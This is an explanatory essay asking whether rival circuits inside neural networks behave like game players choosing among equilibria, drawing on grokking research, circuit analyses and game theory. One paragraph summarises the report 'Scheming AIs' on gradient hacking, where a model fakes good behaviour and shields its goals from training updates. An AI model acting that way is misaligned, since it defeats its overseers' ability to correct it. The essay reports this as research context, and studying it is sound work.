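# Do competing circuits inside neural networks behave like players selecting among equilibria?

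## Circuits, training, and games with more than one equilibrium

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives good answers on a collection of examples. Partway through, one network can contain two mechanisms for the same job, such as one that has stored the answers to the training examples and one that works them out. Their relative strength shifts as training continues, and researchers often describe the shift as a competition. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) attributed a sudden improvement in a small network to competition between two largely separate groups of neurons. More recently, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes wave frequencies competing inside a single neuron until one dominates.

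Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's success depends on what the others do. It explains why the same situation can settle into more than one stable state, or equilibrium, and offers several theories of equilibrium selection, which is how a process reaches one equilibrium rather than another. Whether any of this applies to mechanisms inside a neural network is an open question.

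### How training changes a network

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list the ingredients of training as an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. The architecture fixes the form of the function the network computes but leaves the weights free. The objective, usually called the loss, is a single number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the data. The learning rule starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the loss.

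The standard learning rule is gradient descent. For every weight, the computer works out how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, and each weight then moves a small distance against its own slope:

new w = w − η × (slope of the loss at w)

The small positive number η is the learning rate. For example, a network with a single weight w might have the loss (w² − 1)², which is zero at w = 1 and w = −1 and positive everywhere else. At w = 0.5 the slope is −1.5, so the update increases w, and repeated small steps bring it to 1. Starting at −0.5 leads to −1 in the same way. Both values are resting points, and the positive numbers form the basin of attraction of 1, the set of starting points from which the process ends there. The slope is also zero at w = 0, but after the slightest push in either direction the weight moves away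 and does not return.

Simon and colleagues compare this to mechanics, where a physical system settles into equilibrium at a low point of its potential energy, with no net force acting on it. Game theory defines equilibrium differently, and it is not obvious that the two kinds coincide.

Real training adds two complications. Computing the slope over the whole dataset is expensive, so each update normally uses a small random batch of examples. Suppose that four examples have slopes of 1, 2, 3 and 6 for some weight. The true average is 3, but a batch of one example gives 1, 2, 3 or 6. These errors average out to zero over many draws, yet any single step can go astray, and this randomness is gradient noise. The other complication is weight decay, a penalty that shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay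 in Modern Deep Learning?*, write the full update in a form that separates the parts:

new w = (1 − ηλ) w − η × (true slope) + η × (noise)

λ sets the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, values common in the experiments below, decay shrinks a weight by a thousandth at every step. With decay alone, about 37 per cent of the weight would remain after 1,000 steps and almost nothing after 10,000. A weight therefore stays large only if the slope of the loss keeps offsetting the decay.

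D'Angelo and colleagues argue that weight decay helps modern networks by altering the path of training, not by keeping the function simple, which is the textbook explanation. They trained image classifiers with large and with small learning rates, then lowered the rate to the same final value in every run. Runs with the same decay strength ended with the same training loss and overall weight size but made different numbers of errors on new images. So the quantity that training minimises, even including the penalty on weight size, does not determine which network training produces.

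### What researchers call a circuit

A list of a neural network's weights explains very little by itself. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed explaining networks in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to something recognisable, such as a curve at a particular angle. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them. In an image classifier, they traced how the network combines detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog-head detector, and detectors for wheels and windows into a car detector. They described their general claims as speculative.

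The idea has since become standard in mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation that contributes to some behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are flows of information. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that can reproduce a given behaviour on a set of test queries.

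To describe circuits as rivals, we need a slightly narrower definition of a circuit, as a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation from input to output. Only such a part produces an answer that another part could also produce. A mechanism that adds two numbers may have a rival in this sense, but a curve detector does not.

Barez and colleagues also warn that circuit analyses are often incomplete. An analysis can find a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether the pathway is sufficient on its own or works jointly with others. Two circuits that appear to compete might therefore be parts of one mechanism.

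### Grokking

The best-known case of apparent rivalry between circuits comes from modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 95 + 5 gives 3. The complete addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries, and researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 12 comes just before 13, so it can learn how the numbers are related only from the table.

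Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on this table and on similar ones. The networks were transformers, the architecture also used in large language models, and had about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. That is more than enough to memorise every answer in the table. In their most striking run, the task was division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training. The network was nearly perfect on the training half in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did barely better than guessing until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. They named this late jump from memorised training answers to correct answers on unseen cases "grokking". According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the discovery came about partly by chance, when a member of the team went on holiday and forgot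 to stop a run.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the effect by training a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100 per cent. Accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low, then rose to nearly 100 per cent after around 10,000 passes through the data. Five runs from different random starts all showed this pattern.

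The conditions for grokking vary from one set-up to another, and neither weight decay nor gradient noise is always necessary. In a related task, composing permutations, Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other changes to training, and that adding noise also helped. The size of the training set also matters a great deal. When it was about 25 to 30 per cent of the permutation table, removing a further 1 per cent of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking when they left out regularisation, the family of techniques that includes weight decay. But the million-step run of Power and colleagues had no weight decay, and the networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked with updates computed on the full training set, and so without gradient noise.

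The word "memorised" is also a little loose. Merrill and colleagues noticed that on modular addition, accuracy on unseen pairs was above chance well before the jump. It matched the share of unseen pairs whose swapped version was in the training set, so the early network had already learned that a + b equals b + a. On division, where order matters, accuracy before the jump was close to zero.

Accuracy curves measure only the network's outputs, so they cannot show whether two circuits coexisted or one mechanism gradually turned into another. The leading explanation is that a circuit that computes the answer can work with smaller weights than one that stores it. The evidence for this comes from examining the network's internals.

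### Games, and why some have several equilibria

A game has players, a set of options for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on what all of them choose. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Some games have only one equilibrium, so players have no selection to make. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. In the version in Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004), a player whose partner cooperates gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, and a player whose partner defects gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting gives the higher payoff in either case, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

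Several equilibria become possible when the best option depends on what the other player does. The stag hunt, which Skyrms takes from a passage in Rousseau, is the standard example. Two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag or a hare. Bringing down a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter's own payoffs are as follows:

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
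|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0. Neither hunter gains by switching alone, so both combinations are Nash equilibria. The combinations in which one hunts stag and the other hare are not, because the hunter who hunts stag alone would do better by switching to hare.

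Hunting stag together is payoff-dominant, meaning it gives every player a higher payoff. Hunting hare is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice when the other player's behaviour is uncertain. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare yields 3 regardless, so stag is better only if p is above 3/4. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so puts p at one half, expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare.

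If a hare is worth h instead of 3, the threshold becomes h/4. For any h below 2, a completely uncertain hunter should hunt stag, so the equilibrium in which both hunt stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses at random and, when a hare is worth 3, hunts stag with probability 3/4. It corresponds to w = 0 in the one-weight network, because a slight change in the odds makes one option strictly better.

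None of this determines where two hunters will end up. Skyrms (2001) points out in *The Stag Hunt* that rational choice theory makes a hunter's decision depend on beliefs about the other hunter but doesn't explain how those beliefs change. He therefore turned to a large population in which any strategy with an above-average payoff becomes more common. With the payoffs above, stag hunting takes over if more than 75 per cent of the population hunts stag at the start, and hare hunting takes over if fewer do, so the basin of attraction of hare hunting is three times the size of the other. Laboratory groups behaved in much the same way in the experiments Skyrms reviews, with some converging on stag and others on hare depending on how their members began. Rare random errors, however, favour hare in the very long run.

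The population version matters for neural networks because it does not require players to deliberate. Hunters can drift towards whichever strategy is doing better at the moment, much as gradient descent follows the local slope. So circuits cannot be ruled out as players just because they lack beliefs or intentions, although other objections may succeed.

### Three claims inside one question

The idea that competing circuits behave like players selecting among equilibria combines three claims. The first is that circuits are players, meaning that a network really divides into units with their own options and with payoffs that depend on what the other units do. The second is that training has several equilibria, so the same task and data could have produced a different mechanism. The third is that a known rule determines which equilibrium training reaches, whether through the starting weights,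 the noise or something else.

Some of these claims can be true when others are false, so evidence for one should not count as evidence for the rest. The one-weight network has two stable resting points and a selection rule, the sign of the starting value, but it contains nothing that anyone would call a player. The prisoner's dilemma has players but only one equilibrium, so selection is trivial. A stag hunt between two strangers has players and more than one equilibrium, but there is no agreed rule for predicting which one they will reach.

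In grokking, the memorising phase that comes before generalisation is not an equilibrium, however long it lasts, because training reliably leaves it. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did so in all five runs, with no random noise in the updates to push them out. The states in which training ends are better evidence for more than one equilibrium. Quanta Magazine reports that when Ziming Liu and colleagues at MIT trained many networks on modular arithmetic, about 40 per cent of the algorithms they found were variants of two known types, and the team could not decipher the others.

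The claim about a selection rule matters most in practice. If it is true, someone who knew the data, the training settings and a few facts about the starting weights could predict which mechanism a finished network would contain, and so how it would answer inputs that no test had covered. At present, the dependable way to find out is to train the network and examine it. Simon and colleagues stress that every weight and gradient can be recorded, and they attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the interactions. A useful rule would have to be far shorter than the training run it replaces. For a simplified form of training on modular addition, He and colleagues derive a rule in which the starting strength and alignment of the frequencies in a neuron determine which of them survives. Their experiments used a network of 512 hidden neurons that adds numbers modulo 23.

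## What would make a circuit a player

A game needs players, so the claim that circuits are players comes before the other two. A hunter in the stag hunt is clearly a player. The same person is there throughout, can go after a stag or a hare, eats what the hunt brings in, and does better with one option or the other depending on what the other hunter does. Similarly, a unit inside a neural network must have a boundary that persists through training, so that there is one thing to follow. It must also have a set of options, have a payoff that belongs to it and not just to the network as a whole, and respond to what the other units do.

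### Five candidates

Researchers have modeled different things as players. *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (2016) treats each neuron as a player. In *Pruning as a Game*, Shah and Khan (2025) allow a player to be a single weight, a neuron or a larger group of weights. *The outcomes of generative AI are exactly the Nash equilibria* (2024) uses whole layers as players, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses the training examples. The table compares these candidates with circuits under ordinary training.

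| Candidate | Lasting boundary | Options | Payoff of its own | Response to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight | Yes | Any value | Only its decay penalty | Yes, through its slope |
| Neuron | Yes | Values of its weights | Only its decay penalty | Yes, through its slopes |
| Layer | Yes | Values of its weights | Only its decay penalty | Yes, through its slopes |
| Circuit | In doubt | Its strength and what it computes | Only its decay penalty | Yes, through its slopes |
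| Training example | Yes | Which cue the network uses for it | Its own term in the loss | Yes, through the shared weights |

Weights, neurons and layers have clear boundaries because the architecture fixes them. But a single neuron rarely produces an answer, so competition between neurons does not amount to competition between mechanisms. The case for assigning payoffs is strongest for training examples, since the loss is an average with one term for each example. But an example does nothing during training, and its "option" is just how the network classifies it.

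Some of these games take place in a network whose weights are fixed. In the game between layers, each layer settles on an output. In *Competition, stability, and functionality in excitatory-inhibitory neural circuits* (2025), each neuron adjusts its activity to lower its own energy function. Any equilibria of these games are patterns of activity in a given network, so they cannot explain why training produces one network rather than another.

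### Where a circuit begins and ends

Merrill and colleagues give the clearest example of one group of neurons taking over from another. They trained a network on sparse parity, where the input is a list of 40 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of three of them. The three positions never change, but the network has to learn them from examples. If those positions hold 1, −1 and −1, the answer is 1 whatever the other 37 numbers are. The network had one layer of 1,000 hidden neurons, and it grokked the task when trained on 1,000 examples.

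To find the neurons responsible for the answers, Merrill and colleagues ranked the hidden neurons by the size of their incoming weights. They then kept the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that still gave the full network's answer on every input in a chosen set. This number fell by orders of magnitude when accuracy on new inputs jumped. At the end, six neurons were enough in three of the runs and eight in the other two. Eight is the number expected if each of the 2 × 2 × 2 combinations of the three relevant numbers had its own neuron, and they prove that a smaller design needs only six. A design with four neurons is also possible, but it did not appear in any of the runs.

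They then traced the surviving neurons back through training. Until shortly before the jump, the survivors' weights were on average about as large as those of the other neurons or a random group of the same size. Then the survivors' weights grew rapidly while the rest decayed. The neurons that had dominated during memorisation grew slightly before the jump and then died out. After the jump, the survivors alone reproduced the full network's predictions, while the remaining neurons' predictions matched them less and less.

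This is good evidence that two largely separate groups of neurons controlled the network at different times. But Merrill and colleagues separated the groups in hindsight, by picking the surviving neurons and tracing them back through training. Early in training, the size of the survivors' weights did not distinguish them from the rest. The second group is every other neuron, and these need not form a single mechanism.

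The size of the surviving group also depends on how the training algorithm distributes the learning signal among neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31, with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. With a standard training method, the weights leaving that layer were as concentrated as if about 154 neurons shared the work equally. When the researchers rescaled the learning signal so that every neuron received the same amount, the figure rose to about 254. Both kinds of network added numbers by representing them as angles on a circle, so the same mechanism can involve different numbers of neurons. Switching to the rescaled signal after grokking raised the effective share of neurons in use from 60 per cent to more than 95 per cent within 300 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen sums stayed above 98 per cent.

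Something similar happens in language models without any special intervention. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through training on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text. In a model with 160 million weights, one attention head, a transformer component that carries information from one position in a text to another, began copying names to the end of the sentence after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. As individual heads lost such roles, other heads took them over, and the overall sequence of steps stayed stable. The circuit survived this turnover only if it is defined by what it computes rather than as a fixed list of parts.

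Even a trained network may not have a unique list of parts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit in the network in isolation and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations each as a series of logical steps. Networks trained on several such functions at once had fewer alternatives, so spare capacity probably accounts for some of the alternatives in the XOR network.

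In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Ann passed the salt to" with the right name. The researchers searched for a small set of connections that could do this with all the others switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. Both sets scored 100 per cent. Each had about 1,200 connections, roughly 4 per cent of the total, but they shared only 96. After 20 searches, just 11 connections appeared in every set. Chen and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which features overlap on the same neurons instead of each having its own. Many connections then add a little to the answer, and different selections can reach nearly the same total.

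Although the two sets have little in common, the second was not an independent player, because it could not take over from the first. When Chen and colleagues switched off the first set and left everything else running, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about the level of guessing, even though more than 1,100 connections from the second set were still in place.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on how common real alternatives are. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 influential neurons for each question put to three small language models, then tested all 4,096 combinations of overwriting them. Among the questions where overwriting all 12 changed the answer, overwriting either of two groups with no neurons in common also changed it for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. This was more common when the model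 was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for "sure" after seeing some of the results. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, deleting the circuit for the concept of animacy from four models and searching again by the same method turned up no strong, compact replacement. A circuit's boundary can also fail to separate important components from the rest of the network. In one test in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), deleting a circuit did no more damage than deleting a random set of components of the same size.

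*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. The team extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five language models, using common words in some searches and rare words in others. The circuits had different connections, but the connections found with one kind of word also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. The team then trained small networks to follow two rules, copying a word from the prompt after one cue and ignoring the prompt to give a memorised answer after the other. In six of these networks, deleting components confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the search method detected the difference.

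Researchers should not count every circuit they can extract as a separate player, because many are samples of the same mechanism. Mechanisms that compute different things, such as memorising and calculating, have a better claim to be separate players, but even they may be only partly separate. Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which the circuits for two different tasks in a version of GPT-2 shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) adds a further complication, because it found that reasonable choices of method produced different circuits, which were not interchangeable in function.

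### Options and payoffs

A circuit's most natural strategy is its strength, meaning how much its output contributes to the network's answer. Shah and Khan apply this idea to groups of weights, multiplying each group by a participation level between 0 and 1. Each group's payoff is a benefit, which depends on the slope of the loss, minus a penalty, which rises with the size of the weights, the participation level and the overlap with other groups. Training alternates between adjusting the weights to reduce the loss and adjusting each participation level to increase that group's payoff. If a group's penalty exceeds its benefit, its participation falls to zero and the algorithm removes it. They tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits, with 768 neurons as the players.

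Here the players have options and payoffs because Shah and Khan specified them. They could have specified others, and the payoffs need not match the purpose of training. As printed, the benefit is positive when raising a group's participation would increase the loss, which training is meant to reduce.

Ordinary training gives each neuron something that looks a little like a private payoff. Sager and colleagues found that a neuron stays in use when its learning signal is large compared with the decay acting on its weights. The decay is the neuron's own penalty, because it depends on no other neuron's weights, but the learning signal comes from the slope of a loss that all the neurons share.

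### Choosing, spreading and relabelling

In the weakest sense, "player" is just a new label for part of an optimisation problem. *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* points out that any neural network becomes a game if we treat its neurons as players. This can be useful because theorems about games then apply to training. For example, some learning rules guarantee that a player will do almost as well in the long run as if it had used the best single option throughout, whatever the other players do. But because this description fits every network, we can't use it to determine whether a particular network contains competing circuits.

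In the strongest sense, a player chooses an option because of what it will bring about. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for this: roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose a researcher reverses the sign of the weight that carries a circuit's output to the answer, so that the output now does harm. If the other weights stay frozen, the circuit keeps producing the same output. If training resumes, gradient descent will repair the circuit or shrink it, but then the training algorithm is doing the adapting. Counting the circuit and the algorithm together as an agent would leave one agent rather than several, because the same algorithm also adjusts every rival circuit.

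Parts of a network can also react to one another during a single run. Makou and colleagues describe earlier work on the Hydra effect, in which some attention heads contribute more after researchers disable others. This meets the requirement of a response, but training fixed the reaction in the weights, and no head compares its options.

A circuit would come closer to choosing if it represented the training process and acted on that representation. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, calls this "gradient hacking". For instance, a model might perform well only while its goals stayed the same, so that any update that changed them would make its performance worse. The main objection is that a model may have no access to its own weights, which would make it hard to predict how its behaviour would affect an update. The report suggests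 testing the ability directly by giving a model access to some weights and asking it to modify them. The circuits that add numbers or compute parity have no known representation of training, so the idea of gradient hacking does not apply to them.

Evolutionary game theory, the approach behind Skyrms's population of stag hunters, uses "player" in a sense between relabelling and choosing. *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory*, a page from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, describes strategies as taking over the role of players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a standard example from the biologist John Maynard Smith, a contest over food. Hawks fight until one is injured, while doves retreat from hawks and share with other doves. Suppose the food is worth 2 and an injury subtracts 4. A hawk gets 2 against a dove but −1 on average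 against another hawk, and a dove gets 1 against a dove and 0 against a hawk. Hawks therefore spread when they are rare and decline when they are common, and the population settles at half hawks and half doves.

Gradient descent can produce the same kind of spreading. Consider a simple model in which each circuit's output passes through two equal positive weights in a row, and call their product the circuit's strength, s. The network's answer is the sum of the circuits' outputs, each multiplied by its strength, and the loss is half the average squared error. Let c measure how well a circuit's output matches the remaining error, averaged over the training examples. For very small steps with weight decay λ, the strength changes at the rate

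rate of change of s = 2s(c − λ)

The strength appears on the right because the slope for each of the two weights contains the other weight as a factor. Sager and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified network, in which each unit grows in proportion to its size. If p is a circuit's share of the total strength, then

rate of change of p = 2p(c − average c)

where the average weights each circuit by its share. The decay cancels because it is the same for every circuit. Apart from a factor that affects only the speed, this is the replicator equation, the standard description in evolutionary game theory of how successful strategies spread.

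For example, suppose the correct answers are all 1 or −1, and one circuit is right on 95 per cent of the training examples and another on 80 per cent. While the network's answer is still close to zero, c is 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second. If both start with a strength of 0.0001 and decay is negligible, after 4 units of time they reach about 0.13 and 0.012, so the better circuit's share of their combined strength rises from 50 to 92 per cent. As it supplies more of the answer, the remaining error shrinks, and so does c for any other circuit that does the same job. Each circuit's growth therefore depends on what the others contribute, although no circuit selects its own strength.

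So gradient descent supports the evolutionary sense of "player", at least for circuits of this kind. If a circuit's strength were a single weight, its growth would not be proportional to its size, and the replicator equation would not hold. The match is not exact, because training changes what a circuit computes as well as how strong it is. A circuit that begins by memorising may not stay the same strategy, whereas a hawk's offspring are also hawks. A hawk's payoff is food that a dove loses, but a circuit's payoff, c, is a slope of the loss that all circuits share, so a circuit grows only when its growth would reduce the whole network's error.

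## The game that training defines when every part shares one loss

Circuits that share one loss are players with the same payoff. Such a game can still have several equilibria, and some can be much worse than others for every player.

### Training written out as a game

Schuurmans and Zinkevich (2016), in *Deep Learning Games*, translate training exactly into a game. They begin with a one-layer network and two players. The protagonist chooses the weights. For each training example, the antagonist chooses a straight line that never rises above that example's loss curve. The antagonist's payoff is the average height of these lines at the network's outputs, and the protagonist's payoff is minus that amount. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice.

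Suppose a network's output is its single weight w, and the correct answer for its only example is 1, so the loss is (w − 1)². If w = 0, the antagonist's best line is 1 − 2w, which touches the loss curve at w = 0 and has the same slope there. The protagonist's payoff against that line is 2w − 1, so it gains by raising w, and w = 0 is not an equilibrium. If w = 1, the antagonist's best line is flat at zero. The protagonist then gets 0 whatever it does, and the antagonist has no higher line to choose. This is the only equilibrium, and it is also where the loss is lowest. Schuurmans and Zinkevich prove that equilibria and loss minima also coincide for any one-layer network whose loss is convex, or bowl-shaped.

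In a deeper network, every unit except the inputs has a protagonist, which chooses the weights on the connections entering that unit, and a helper, called a zanni after the servants of Italian comedy. The helper chooses straight lines that stay on or below the unit's activation function, the curve that turns the unit's total input into its output. The helper's payoff is the height of its lines at the unit's total input, so its best line touches the curve there. There is still one antagonist, and the protagonists all receive the same payoff, which is the negative of the antagonist's.

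For any given weights, the helpers and the antagonist have exactly one combination of best choices. When they make those choices, every protagonist's payoff equals minus the network's loss, and the gradient of the payoff is minus the gradient of the loss. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a network, amounts to working out these best choices. If one protagonist then changes its weights while all the other players keep their choices fixed, its payoff changes linearly. It can therefore increase its payoff unless the gradient is zero or a limit on the weights prevents the change.

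By the main theorem, a combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the helpers and the antagonist make their best choices and the weights meet the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. If the weights can take any value, these conditions require the slope of the loss to be zero for every weight. If the weights are limited, for example by a cap on the total size of those entering a unit, the conditions also allow points on the boundary where the downhill direction points straight out of the permitted region. The proof needs smooth activation functions, so it covers the popular ReLU function, which has a kink, only through smooth approximations.

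The mechanical and game-theoretic kinds of equilibrium can therefore coincide exactly, but the theorem uses a weak kind of equilibrium to show this. For example, the one-weight loss (w² − 1)² can also be produced by a unit that squares its input. At w = 0 the helper's best line is flat, so the protagonist's payoff does not depend on w, and w = 0 counts as an equilibrium. But w = 0 is a local maximum of the real loss, so moving w slightly in either direction lowers it. Schuurmans and Zinkevich also note that several protagonists may be able to improve on an equilibrium together when none of them can do so alone.

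The game also led to a training method based on regret matching. Each protagonist keeps a running total of how much better it would have done with each option that puts its whole weight allowance on a single connection. It then mixes these options in proportion to their totals, ignoring any that are negative. On handwritten digits, a network trained this way, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, made fewer errors on new images than networks trained by standard methods, and 32, 26 and 63 per cent of the weights in its three sets of connections were zero. The regret-matching players had a cap on weight size that the standard methods did not, so the games differed, and the comparison does not show that players who learn differently reach different equilibria of the same game.

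### One function for every player's incentives

In the simpler game without the helpers and the antagonist, each weight, unit or circuit is a player whose payoff is minus the loss. This is a potential game, a class that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1996. In a potential game, when one player changes its choice and the others do not, the change in its payoff equals the change in a function common to all players, called the potential. Because all the players here have the same payoff, that payoff is the potential.

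Weight decay does not change this. Suppose each weight's payoff is minus the error on the data, minus its own decay penalty. When one weight changes, the penalties on the others stay the same, so its gain equals the fall in the total loss, including all penalties. The decay penalty is the only part of the loss that belongs to a circuit alone, and it creates no conflict with the rest of the network. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, splits a normal form game into component games, each with its own set of active players whose choices affect payoffs, and proves that the game has a potential exactly when the active players in each component have identical payoffs. In training, the error on the data is a component in which every weight is active, and each decay penalty is a component with one active weight.

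A game can have a potential even when its players' payoffs differ, as in the stag hunt. Set the potential to 0 when both hunt hare. A hunter who switches to stag alone loses 3, so the potential falls to −3. If the other hunter follows, that hunter gains 1, and the potential rises to −2. Because the potential tracks only what each player gains or loses by switching alone, it is highest when both hunt hare, even though both would be better off hunting stag.

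In training, however, the potential is minus the loss, so the outcome with the highest potential is also the best for every player. Several theories of equilibrium selection favour the highest potential, which is hare in the stag hunt but the lowest loss in training. Ui's *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games* shows that equilibria with the highest potential are generically robust, meaning that if the players are slightly unsure what game they are in, some equilibrium of the uncertain game still produces nearly the same behaviour. Some noisy learning processes also favour these equilibria in the long run.

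Circuits that share a payoff can still compete. Suppose two circuits have strengths s₁ and s₂, the network's answer is s₁ + s₂, and the correct answer is 1. With the loss (1 − s₁ − s₂)²/2, the negative gradient for each strength is 1 − s₁ − s₂. If the first strength reaches 1 while the second is still 0, the gradient is zero and the second does not grow, even if it could do the job equally well. Circuits that share a loss compete only as substitutes, and neither gains from the other's failure. Every combination with s₁ + s₂ = 1 is an equilibrium with the same payoff, so the potential gives no reason to expect one rather than another.

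Players with a common goal can also get in each other's way. If both circuits start at 0 and each makes its best correction at the same time, both jump to 1 and the answer becomes 2, which is as wrong as before. Both then jump back to 0, and the cycle repeats. Gradient descent avoids this cycle by taking small steps. Each step closes a fraction 2η of the remaining gap, so the answer approaches 1 as long as the learning rate η is below 1. The potential guarantees steady progress when players move one at a time, or together in small enough steps.

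Liu, Chen and Theodorou (2021), in *Dynamic Game Theoretic Neural Optimizer*, study this lack of coordination by treating layers as players that choose their weights. They show that standard methods, including gradient descent, take the same steps as players seeking an open-loop Nash equilibrium, in which each layer's decision depends only on the network's original input. They then designed methods in which a layer's update also accounts for the signals reaching it and how other layers will respond. In a test on handwritten digits, the same optimiser tended to train better when they gave it more of this information. All layers shared the same loss throughout, so a shared payoff does not by itself make the players coordinate well.

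### Two weights that need each other

Substitutes are only half of the picture, because parts of a circuit usually depend on one another. Consider a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. With an input of 1, a correct answer of 1 and weight decay of strength λ, the loss is

L = (1 − ab)²/2 + λ(a² + b²)/2

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At a = b = 0 the output is 0 and the loss is 1/2. If a alone increases, the output is still 0, because b multiplies it by zero, and the decay penalty goes up. The same is true of b. Neither weight can gain alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

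But if both weights move to a small value ε, the loss becomes

L = 1/2 − (1 − λ)ε² + ε⁴/2

which is below 1/2. With λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, for instance, it falls from 0.5 to about 0.491. The lowest points are at a = b = √(1 − λ) and a = b = −√(1 − λ). For λ = 0.1 that means weights of about 0.949 or −0.949 and a loss of 0.095. These points are Nash equilibria too, so the game has three equilibria, and one of them is much worse than the other two.

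Gradient descent would stay at zero if it started exactly there, since both slopes are zero, but training starts from random weights. Close to zero, the sum a + b grows at a rate of (1 − λ) times its size, while the difference a − b shrinks at a rate of (1 + λ) times its size. So training moves away from zero unless the starting weights are exactly opposite. If the steps are small, it ends at the positive minimum when a + b starts positive and at the negative minimum when a + b starts negative.

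Players who made separate decisions could remain at zero. Suppose each weight has only two options, 0 and 0.949. The common payoff, minus the loss, is then as follows:

| | b = 0.949 | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.949 | −0.095 | −0.545 |
| a = 0 | −0.545 | −0.5 |

A player at 0 should switch only if it thinks the probability that the other will switch is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 1/11 here. Two players who each expect the other to stay will therefore both stay. Gradient descent has no such threshold, because both weights can grow by tiny amounts at the same time, and growth in each increases the pressure on the other to grow.

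Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) give an example with the same structure in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*. One player chooses x to minimise x²/2 + 2xy, and the other chooses y to minimise y²/2 + 2xy. At x = y = 0, neither player can gain by moving alone, but the point is a saddle of their common potential function, which falls if x and y move by equal amounts in opposite directions. They therefore reject Nash equilibrium as the target for a learning algorithm and look instead for stable fixed points. In a potential game, no small move from a stable fixed point lowers the potential, even if the players move together.

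With a third weight in the chain, the equilibrium at zero gains its own basin of attraction, even though all three weights share one loss. The output is now the product of three weights, so it is tiny when all three are small. At λ = 0.1, raising all three weights from 0 to 0.05 reduces the error term by about 0.000125 but adds 0.000375 in penalties. If the three weights start out equal and positive, gradient descent returns them to zero from any value below about 0.1. From any higher value, small steps lead to a minimum where each weight is near 0.96 and the loss is about 0.14, compared with 0.5 at zero.

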